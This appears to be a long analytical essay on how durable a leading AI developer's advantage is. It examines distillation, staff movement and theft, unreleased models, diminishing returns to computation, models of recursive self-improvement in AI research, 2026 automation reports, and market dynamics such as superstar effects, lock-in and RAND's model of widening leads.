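Distillation has limits even when a rival can get all the answers it wants. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A rival must also still do much of its own training by trial and error. Distillation is the easiest channel for A to close, since A can keep its best model for itself or for selected customers, but it then gives up revenue from everyone else.

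Staff also spread knowledge when they change employers or talk to friends in the industry. High pay helps A keep them. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But staff also move to A from its rivals, so A gains knowledge this way as well as losing it. Kokotajlo notes that Britain used laws to try to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. He argues that it is much easier to prevent leaks from a single company than from a whole economy.

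How quickly theft lets a rival catch up depends on what is stolen. Soviet spies stole knowledge, but Soviet engineers still had to build the factories and the bomb. Someone who steals a model's trained parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Good security can make this theft much harder, but it can't stop a different company from releasing an equally good open-weight model, which would end A's monopoly at once. Whether any company does so depends partly on business strategy. Meta and Alibaba have both moved away from open releases, while Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek's success.

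Even a rival that knows everything A knows might need three months just for a new training run, and A would keep improving in that time. Epoch doubts that all forms of copying together could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, which is roughly what the smaller Chinese developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. B has as many chips as A, so it can make much better use of what it learns than those developers could.

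### The part of a lead that outsiders can't see

Developers use their models internally before they release them. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, and the public first saw it in March 2023. OpenAI therefore had the model for about seven months before rivals could test it, imitate it or train on its answers.

Rivals have unreleased models too, so developer A's internal lead over developer B equals its public lead plus A's delay before release, minus B's delay. Suppose B releases a model as good as A's four months after A does. If A kept its model private for seven months and B kept its own private for two, A's internal lead was nine months. If B also kept its model private for seven months, the internal lead was four months, the same as the public lead.

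Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too short because the leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models. Its index can include only models with enough public test results. For example, the data behind its ranking of leaders list an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score. A long public lead is therefore good evidence that a developer is ahead, but a short one does little to rule that out.

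Secrecy also makes the lead last longer. While A keeps its model private, rivals cannot distil it and may not know which problem to work on. Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario begins when the leading companies "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries while still using everyone else's published research.

### Do diminishing returns make models converge?

Rivals might catch up even without copying, if extra computing power eventually buys very little. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it does. They compare a leading developer, whose budget grows 3.57-fold every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Their measure of performance is *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. For a model trained with an amount of computation C, they use this formula:

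loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No model can get its loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each doubling of computation removes only about 10% of the loss above that floor. Both developers also benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year), so even the $1,000 developer's effective computation grows almost fourfold every year.

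The growth rates in the paper imply the following, if both developers start with $1,000.

| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | How long the $1,000 developer needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 2.8 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.19 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 years |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then closes, which is the convergence the paper describes, but the lead in time keeps growing. Whether rivals catch up in practice depends on how much the last small improvements in loss are worth.

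Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to treat loss as a stand-in for useful capability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the leader's advantage on the test first grows and then disappears. But good models' scores inevitably converge on a test with a maximum score, and the researchers acknowledge that the disappearing advantage may reflect the test more than the models. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. The amount rises as the gap closes, but by their formula it would still be only about 30 tokens after ten years.

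Long tasks are a bigger problem for the argument. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. The two models score almost the same on a one-step test. In the paper's version of this effect, the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps increases.

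The formula also assumes a fixed task, predicting human text. That was a reasonable description of training a few years ago, but developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and on data written by other models. Models trained this way can learn things that no human text contains, so they have no obvious floor to converge on. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result still holds for them.

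The paper also assumes that better algorithms reach the $1,000 developer as fast as they reach the leader, as in Kokotajlo's wind analogy. If the small developer benefited only from cheaper hardware, the gap in loss would peak at about 0.55 instead of 0.20, and only after almost six years. So the paper shows that money alone may not buy a lasting advantage when everyone shares the same methods. But A's tool is a better method, and if A gained its lead by keeping the tool secret, diminishing returns to chips would do little to erode that lead.

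The evidence in the paper is also mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have come remarkably close to the best models at any price. But when models were compared by size, a rough proxy for training cost, the gap was constant or growing. The difference makes sense because falling prices let someone with a fixed budget run a much larger model each year. However, a richer company has usually trained that model and chosen to sell access to it, and A could choose not to.

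## When a lead in AI research feeds on itself

So far A's tool has sped up 40% of its work by a fixed factor. If that work is AI research, the tool also helps A build a better tool, and the factor may keep rising. A's next model will probably also be better at hacking, persuasion and chip design. People who think a single capability could be decisive usually mean AI research, because it improves all the others.

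*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the argument to the whole world. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort should grow much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with larger gains in mathematics and computational biology than in drug development, which needs slow experiments.

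AI could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at other things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A computer can easily check whether an algorithm runs faster, so AI might improve quickly at that kind of task and slowly at work that is hard to grade. A would then pull far ahead in programming and mathematics but gain little elsewhere. Cunningham and his coauthors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, although a narrow system might discover something that improves everything else, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

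The usual name for the loop is *recursive self-improvement*. Two of the paper's authors explain in a note for METR (2026) that some people use the phrase for any feedback from one model to the next, and others only for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth. The strength of the feedback is what matters for A and B.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose A's stock of chips stays fixed, so that it can improve its AI only through *software*, which here includes algorithms, data and training methods. Let S be the level of A's software, measured by how much research its AI can do on those chips, and let R be A's research effort. More effort speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. Progress also gets harder as software improves, because researchers find the easy improvements first.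 With k as a constant:

growth rate of S = k × R^a / S^b

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as A can hire. If AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to S, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

The ratio r = a/b is the *returns to research*. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion and the slowing case a "fizzle".

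They illustrate the difference with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress is slowing down. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and the following one is shorter still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. In the faster case, the model gives infinite progress after eight months, so its assumptions must fail before then.

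The loop is much weaker while people still do part of the work. If they do 5% of it, the bottleneck formula limits the total speed-up to a factor of 20, however good the AI becomes. In general, if a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by e%, progress accelerates if r × e exceeds 1. When AI does all the research, e equals 1.

### What a lead of 2.2 months is worth

B was 2.2 months behind A when it got A's tool. Suppose A now automates all its AI research and B does the same 2.2 months later, with equally good methods and the same number of chips. Both developers then follow the same path, so they stay 2.2 months apart, like Kokotajlo's two cars. The gap in their capabilities depends on r.

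The next table shows how many times as much research A's AI can do as B's on the same number of chips. It uses a = 0.3, the middle estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), and assumes that software initially doubles every month. After t months of automation, the software level is (1 − (a − b) × 0.69t)^(−1/(a − b)) times its starting value, or 2^t if r is 1.

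| Returns to research (r) | Month 2.2, when B automates | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 10 | 630 |

When B automates, the gap is about the same in every row, because a lead of 2.2 months is worth roughly two doublings. After a year, B is still 2.2 months behind, but the gap has shrunk to a factor of 2.2 if r is 0.7 and grown to a factor of 630 if r is 1.5.

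Whether the gap grows depends only on r, but how quickly it grows also depends on a. Eth and Davidson's examples ignore duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting a to 1. If r is 3, each doubling then takes 63% as long as the one before, compared with 87% if a is 0.3.

A gap of 630 could not last, because software can't improve forever on the same chips. A would slow down as it approached the limit, and B would reach the same point about 2.2 months later. The loop would therefore make A far superior only temporarily, unless A used its lead to stop B or to gain an advantage that B could not overcome with better software.

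### How researchers estimate r

Software progress has been fairly steady while research effort has grown, so the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. This means a times the growth rate of R equals b times the growth rate of S, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. An r of 1.4 means that software doubles 1.4 times whenever the total research ever done on it doubles.

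Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, but it is quite uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people who published in the field, which may not match the actual effort. The figure for algorithms in general is even rougher. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

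No one has measured r for fully automated research, so Davidson and Houlden adjusted the image-recognition figure step by step.

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
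| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out. Without the adjustment for methods applied after training, r would end at about 0.8, and without the one for larger hardware, it would end at about 2.1. So a single judgement can determine whether r is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden account for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress speeds up, at least at first. Eth and Davidson gave a range of roughly 0.5 to 2 and put the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware at 30% to 60% if nobody intervened.

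### The objection that experiments need chips

All these estimates come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so chips, rather than people, may have produced much of the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If A had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might be waiting to test their ideas.

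Eth and Davidson reply that with better software, experiments need less computing power. With good enough software, any researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. A could also run small experiments and predict what would happen at larger scales, as OpenAI did when it forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on improvements that need few chips, such as better prompts and tools.

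These replies are persuasive only if small experiments remain informative. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training the best current model, so the computing power they need doesn't fall as the field advances. Some algorithms also help only at large scale. According to one estimate in the paper by Cunningham and his coauthors, algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. However, researchers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because those were the ones they were looking for. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for different ones.

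The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. Davidson and Houlden set it at 1, so extra researchers always help. If it is below 1, *a* falls towards zero as AI researchers multiply, and *r* falls with it. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, but their results were inconclusive. A developer could measure it by giving its research teams random amounts of staff and computing power, but that would be expensive.

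Training time is a smaller problem. A new model can take months to train, and B might catch up while A waits. But A can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making a bigger model. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. When Davidson and Houlden added training time to their simulations, the results hardly changed.

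### How much progress could fit into a year

The simulations start when AI can do the work of every human researcher at a company, with 30 copies for each person, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8. They let r decline as software approaches its limit, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point. They acknowledge that this range involves a lot of guesswork.

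| Amount of AI progress | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year's worth" means total AI progress in a year at the recent pace, including progress from extra chips. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were about three years apart, so the most likely result is a jump at least that large in one year, starting from AI that can already do the work of expert researchers. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years' worth in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

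At three times the recent pace, A's lead of 2.2 months equals 6.6 months of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace it equals 22 months. Both numbers could be too high, because the simulations assume that research is fully automated and that nobody slows it down to check safety or legal risks. They could also be too low, because A would probably keep buying chips.

Rapid progress does not require r to be above 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, roughly matching the present annual gain from software and chips together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. One year's progress, whether very fast or steady, therefore doesn't show whether A is starting to pull away.

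### What developers reported in 2026

The developers' own measures of research automation rose steeply in 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. By the bottleneck formula, even if Claude did 26% of the original work instantly, research overall would be only 1.35 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's finding that its pace of progress had not doubled in a sustained way.

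OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and decide what to work on. OpenAI's researchers were using AI much more. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

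The Decoder reports that METR ran a more direct test of how much agents can discover. Contributors to a public contest had made a small language model train 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the improved code and up to $10,000 of computing power, but they made only small contributions.

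*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Many observers think agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, progress would speed up briefly when A deployed its tool, then slow again. The same would happen if AI improved only one part of training and the rest became a bottleneck.

In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus similarly criticizes the essay in which Anthropic described AI that could build itself, writing that the company had shown only faster coding under human control. That fairly describes the code figures, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites a test of research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. People would have to hand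 over choosing what to try next, among other tasks, before the loop could run without them.

AI's effect on overall progress still looks limited. Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam (September 2026) looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and considered them flat.

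### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and his coauthors tried to calculate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must then at least double research effort. Such a doubling in efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

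Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as they reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then raise research productivity by only about half. If their productivity only doubled, each point raised it by about 4%. Even the 4% figure could overstate the feedback, because research also depends on chips.

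The calculation suggests that the feedback is still too weak, but reasonable changes to its inputs can reverse the result. In one of the paper's estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the returns to research rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% that researchers' own reports imply. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 points, each of those points brought a gain of about 19%.

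The paper projects that the effect of each point will keep rising. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 thought such an acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

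AI developers could narrow the range considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. A headline about automation can't replace those numbers, because Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research while chips kept r × e below 1. B would then gradually close the capability gap while remaining 2.2 months behind.

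## When a better model brings more money and more chips

A can pull further ahead of B without automating its research. It can sell its better model, spend the money on chips and use the chips to train a still better model. B can do the same, so the loop favours A only if a small lead in quality brings in a disproportionate share of the revenue.

### How a small lead in quality can win most of the revenue

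Building a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before the first sale, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. This is a *fixed cost*, meaning it stays the same however many customers the developer has. The *marginal cost*, the cost of serving one more customer, is tiny by comparison. So the developer with the most customers can usually serve each of them most cheaply.

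Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why such markets can reward tiny differences in quality. When singers can only perform live, the best one can fill only one hall a night, which leaves plenty of work for the second best. Recordings let her sell to everyone at almost no extra cost. Few listeners will then choose the second-best singer just to save a little money, so the best singer may earn many times as much even if she is only slightly better.

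Suppose a business gives an AI model 1,000 programming tasks a month, and each failure costs it $50 of staff time. Developer A's model fails on 5% of the tasks and developer B's on 8%, so A's model saves the business $1,500 more a month. If each model costs $500 a month to run and B charges only that, A can charge almost $2,000 and still win the customer. With a million such customers, A makes nearly $1.5 billion a month after running costs. B earns nothing to put towards its training costs, although its model is almost as good.

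Real customers disagree about which model is better, which weakens the result. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical model of the AI industry, uses a number θ for how strongly buyers respond to differences in capability. At equal prices, each developer's market share is proportional to its capability raised to the power θ. A developer that is 10% better than its only rival gets 52% of the market if θ is 1, 72% if θ is 10 and 99% if θ is 50. θ is probably low for drafting emails, where most models are good enough, and high for work in which one mistake is expensive.

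A shortage of chips also helps the second-best developer. A singer's recording costs almost nothing to copy, but every answer from an AI model uses computing power. In Zhang and Zhang's formula, a developer's marginal cost rises steeply as it runs out of spare chips. The part of the price that reflects congestion is five times as high at 90% of capacity as at 50%. If A has enough chips to serve only 60% of customers, the rest must buy from B, however much better A's model is.

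Cheap open-weight models limit how much the leading developer can charge and for how long, but until they match its quality, they may hurt its closest rival more. In the programming example, an open-weight model that fails on 8% of tasks would destroy B's business, because customers could get the same quality at cost. A could still charge for its lower failure rate. A would lose its extra profit only when an open-weight model matched that rate, and in the first half of 2026 open models were several months behind.

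### Lock-in, switching and data

A product can also win because it gets better as more people use it. Economists call this *increasing returns*. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that early chance events can then lock an economy into one technology, even if another would have been better. A century earlier, the economist Alfred Marshall had seen that a market with increasing returns might go to whichever firm got a good start, but he could not say which firm.

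Suppose that in Arthur's model, half the customers value A's product at 10 and B's at 8, while the other half value A's at 8 and B's at 10. Each product becomes worth 0.1 more with every customer it gains. Customers arrive one at a time in random order and at first choose the product they naturally prefer. But once A is more than 20 customers ahead, every later customer chooses A, including those who would naturally prefer B. The random order of arrival alone puts one of the products that far ahead after about 440 customers on average.

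If each new customer made a product less attractive, competing products would settle into stable shares of the market. The Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur* gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out and so shares the market with oil. The page contrasts this with Google's victory over Yahoo and AltaVista.

Two of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. His working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), assumes that each customer chooses once and for good, and that nobody owns either technology or sets its price. In AI, by contrast, a customer of A can try B next month, and B can cut its price to encourage this. The economist Jason Furman argues that easy switching has forced AI companies to pass the gains from innovation on to users (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Jason Furman on AI contestability*,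 2026).

Businesses may find it harder than individuals to switch models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says that companies building on large models all complain of high switching costs. It gives no figures, but the complaint is plausible because a company that has built its software around one model has to retest everything with another. Switching costs would help A keep customers after B catches up, but would also make it harder for A to win B's customers in the first place.

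Increasing returns also need a cause. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which becomes more useful to each railway as more connecting railways adopt it. AI models have little of this *network effect*, because one customer's use of A's model doesn't directly benefit A's other customers.

A's model might improve by learning from its users, though. A better model attracts more users, and their corrections and choices provide training data that can improve it again. This loop is often called a *data flywheel*. Zhang and Zhang calculate that it can tip an evenly divided market towards a single winner if developers learn from data faster than the data lose their value. They derive this threshold from their equations and check it in a simulation, so the result shows what could happen but doesn't measure how strong the effect is today. The flywheel should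 be strongest in work such as programming, where a developer can see whether the answer worked, and weaker where users leave without saying whether the advice was good.

Zhang and Zhang also describe a force that works against a leader, which they call the Red Queen effect. Buyers care how a model compares with its rivals, so a leader that stops investing loses value as rivals improve, even if its own model stays as good as before. If θ is 2 and there are two developers, the value of the leader's model falls twice as fast as the technological frontier advances. One step of their argument is that a rival's improvement makes extra capability less valuable to a company. This holds only if the company has less than half the market, so a developer that already dominates might escape some of the pressure.

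### RAND's model of a lead that widens

Sytsma's RAND report turns the loop between technology, customers and chips into equations. In the two economies he compares, AI can do any work that a person can. Three gaps separate the leader from the follower: *x* is the gap in the quality of their technology, *z* is the gap in how widely they use AI, and *h* is the gap in the hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.1 means a lead of about 10%, and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. The gaps change each year as follows:

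change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger)

change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The income gap is *y*. If investment responds quickly to productivity and costs the same in both economies, *y* equals *x* + *z*, or *x* + *h* when hardware limits the use of AI. If investment responds slowly, the full gap takes longer to appear. The other symbols are fixed numbers.

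| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 each, lasting 3 to 24 months |
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks by itself (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a gap in use shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a gap in hardware shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
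| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Negative values of λ represent diffusion and everything else that helps a follower catch up. With a λ of −0.14 and nothing else affecting it, x would halve in about five years.

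After the head start ends, the feedbacks decide whether the lead grows. If λx is positive, the lead always widens. If it is negative, the lead can still widen in two ways, neither of which needs AI that improves itself. Sytsma calls one the *development flywheel*. It operates when hardware is plentiful and

β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of the loop in which better technology leads to wider use and wider use to better technology. The right side is the strength of the catching up. The other route is the *hardware moat*, which operates when hardware is scarce and

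β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Here extra income buys hardware, the hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the technology that brings in the income.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone. The right side of the flywheel condition is then 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead closes. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead widens.

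Suppose x and z both start at 0.1, which makes the leader about 22% richer. With the weaker feedbacks, the leader is only 3% richer after 20 years. With the stronger ones, catch-up at first shrinks each gap by 0.02 a year, but the other gap widens it by 0.03. After 20 years the leader is 4.4 times as rich, and it would need more than 30 years from the start to become a hundred times as rich.

The moat is harder to build. If λx and λh are −0.2 and β is 0.3, μ has to exceed 0.08. By Sytsma's rough conversion, that means investing about 8% of national output in AI infrastructure every year, close to the 10% he describes as a wartime mobilisation. If β is 1, the highest value he considers, about 3% of national output is enough to build the moat.

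### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values and followed each run for 20 years.

| Length of head start | Lead closes (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

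In the remaining runs, the lead widened but stayed below a factor of 100. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but barely changed how often the lead closed, because closing depends on the feedbacks, which are the same however long the head start lasts.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others. Only two came from the flywheel alone, partly because a shortage of hardware soon limited wider use of AI. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary of the report. A few runs took only three years.

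### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about 62% of the runs he assumes that a lead in technology reinforces itself. In his equations, all of those leads widen. The finding that nearly 80% of leads widen therefore results mostly from the range he chose.

The other 1,500 or so runs are more informative about money and chips. The gap closed in about 840 of them and widened in roughly 650, but it reached a hundredfold in only 82. So in the model, money and chips alone widened a lead fairly often but rarely produced overwhelming dominance within 20 years.

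Readers who disagree with the range can reweight the results. Across all 4,000 runs, 51% reached a hundredfold gap. If only half the runs had included self-reinforcing technology, the figure would be about 42%, assuming the same success rates for runs with and without it. If only a tenth had included it, the figure would be about 13%. A smaller range of positive values would probably lower these figures further, because weaker self-reinforcement takes longer to produce a huge gap.

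The top of the range comes from Eth and Davidson's work on automated research. Sytsma takes the recent growth rate of AI software, 1.4 a year in logarithms, and supposes that automation quadruples it, which adds 4.2. He then assumes that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives diffusion, which leaves about 0.5. Changing either fraction would change the result in proportion.

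Sytsma also seems to use the 0.5 inconsistently. He calculates it as an estimate of how much the gap grows each year, but his model multiplies it by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For smaller leads, the gap grows more slowly in the model than the calculation implies, and for larger ones it grows faster. The equations also set no upper limit on the lead. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, leads that grow forever in the model could instead settle at a very large but finite size.

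"Decisive" is a strong word for some of the runs he puts in that category. On average, the leads that widened without reaching a factor of 100 left the leader only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. They meet his definition because they were still growing, but a follower with three-quarters of the leader's income would have plenty of means to resist. With a hundredfold lead, by contrast, the leader would have 99% of the two economies' combined income.

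### From two economies to two companies

Customers can switch between A and B, which makes their contest less stable than one between two economies. A could win half of B's customers in a month and lose them just as quickly. Both companies also buy chips from many of the same suppliers and can raise money from the same investors, so B does not have to rely only on its own income. Other developers might overtake them both. Sytsma's model does not include third parties or alliances, even for countries.

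His model also assumes competitive markets, so the leader cannot earn the kind of profit that A made in the programming example. With that much market power, A could buy chips faster than his equations allow.

A simpler calculation illustrates how much the loop could help a company. Suppose A and B together take in $100 billion a year, each owns $50 billion worth of chips, and each spends half its revenue on more chips. If A gets 60% of the revenue during the six months in which it alone has its tool, it earns $30 billion to B's $20 billion and buys $15 billion worth of chips to B's $10 billion. A then has $65 billion worth of chips to B's $60 billion, a lead of about 8%.

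That is a small gain from winning so many customers. If algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, 8% more computing power equals just under four weeks of algorithmic progress. This would add to A's 2.2-month lead from using the tool in its own work, but not transform it.

A's lead in chips will grow only if its share of revenue stays above its share of chips, which is now 52%. A has 8% more chips than B, so once both companies have the tool, A must earn over 8% more revenue than B to extend its lead, assuming both still spend half their revenue on chips. That could happen if buyers respond strongly to small differences in quality. If most customers think either model is good enough, A's share of revenue will drift back towards half, and B will catch up in chips.

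More spending on computing does not guarantee more revenue. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* (April 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith wrote that Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue or soon would, despite having much lower computing costs. He attributes this to Anthropic's focus on coding agents, which brought in a great deal of money from businesses.

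### Revenue, spending and prices in 2026

The later revenue figures are very large but uncertain. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, relied on a single source for Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources for OpenAI's. The figures are about two months apart, so they don't show which company is ahead. Together they come to about $135 billion a year. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that all payments for access to AI models came to just over $37 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 total.

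Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in infrastructure in 2026, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is more than five times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all of it goes on AI, but sales of AI models clearly do not pay for most of the new chips. The money comes largely from investors and from other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping.

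B could therefore keep buying chips long after losing customers to A, as long as investors expected it to recover. But investors may lose that confidence. Arthur found that expectations about what other people will choose can strengthen lock-in, and something similar could happen to a developer's funding. If investors decide that A will win, they may fund the chips that make it win before A's revenue could have paid for them.

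The spending also gives a rough idea of how close Sytsma's hardware moat might be. If all $725 billion went to AI infrastructure in the United States, it would be a little over 2% of American output. That is well below the 8% in the example with moderate feedback from use to technology, but not far from the 3% in the most favourable case. Nobody has measured that feedback, so a moat between countries could be close or far off.

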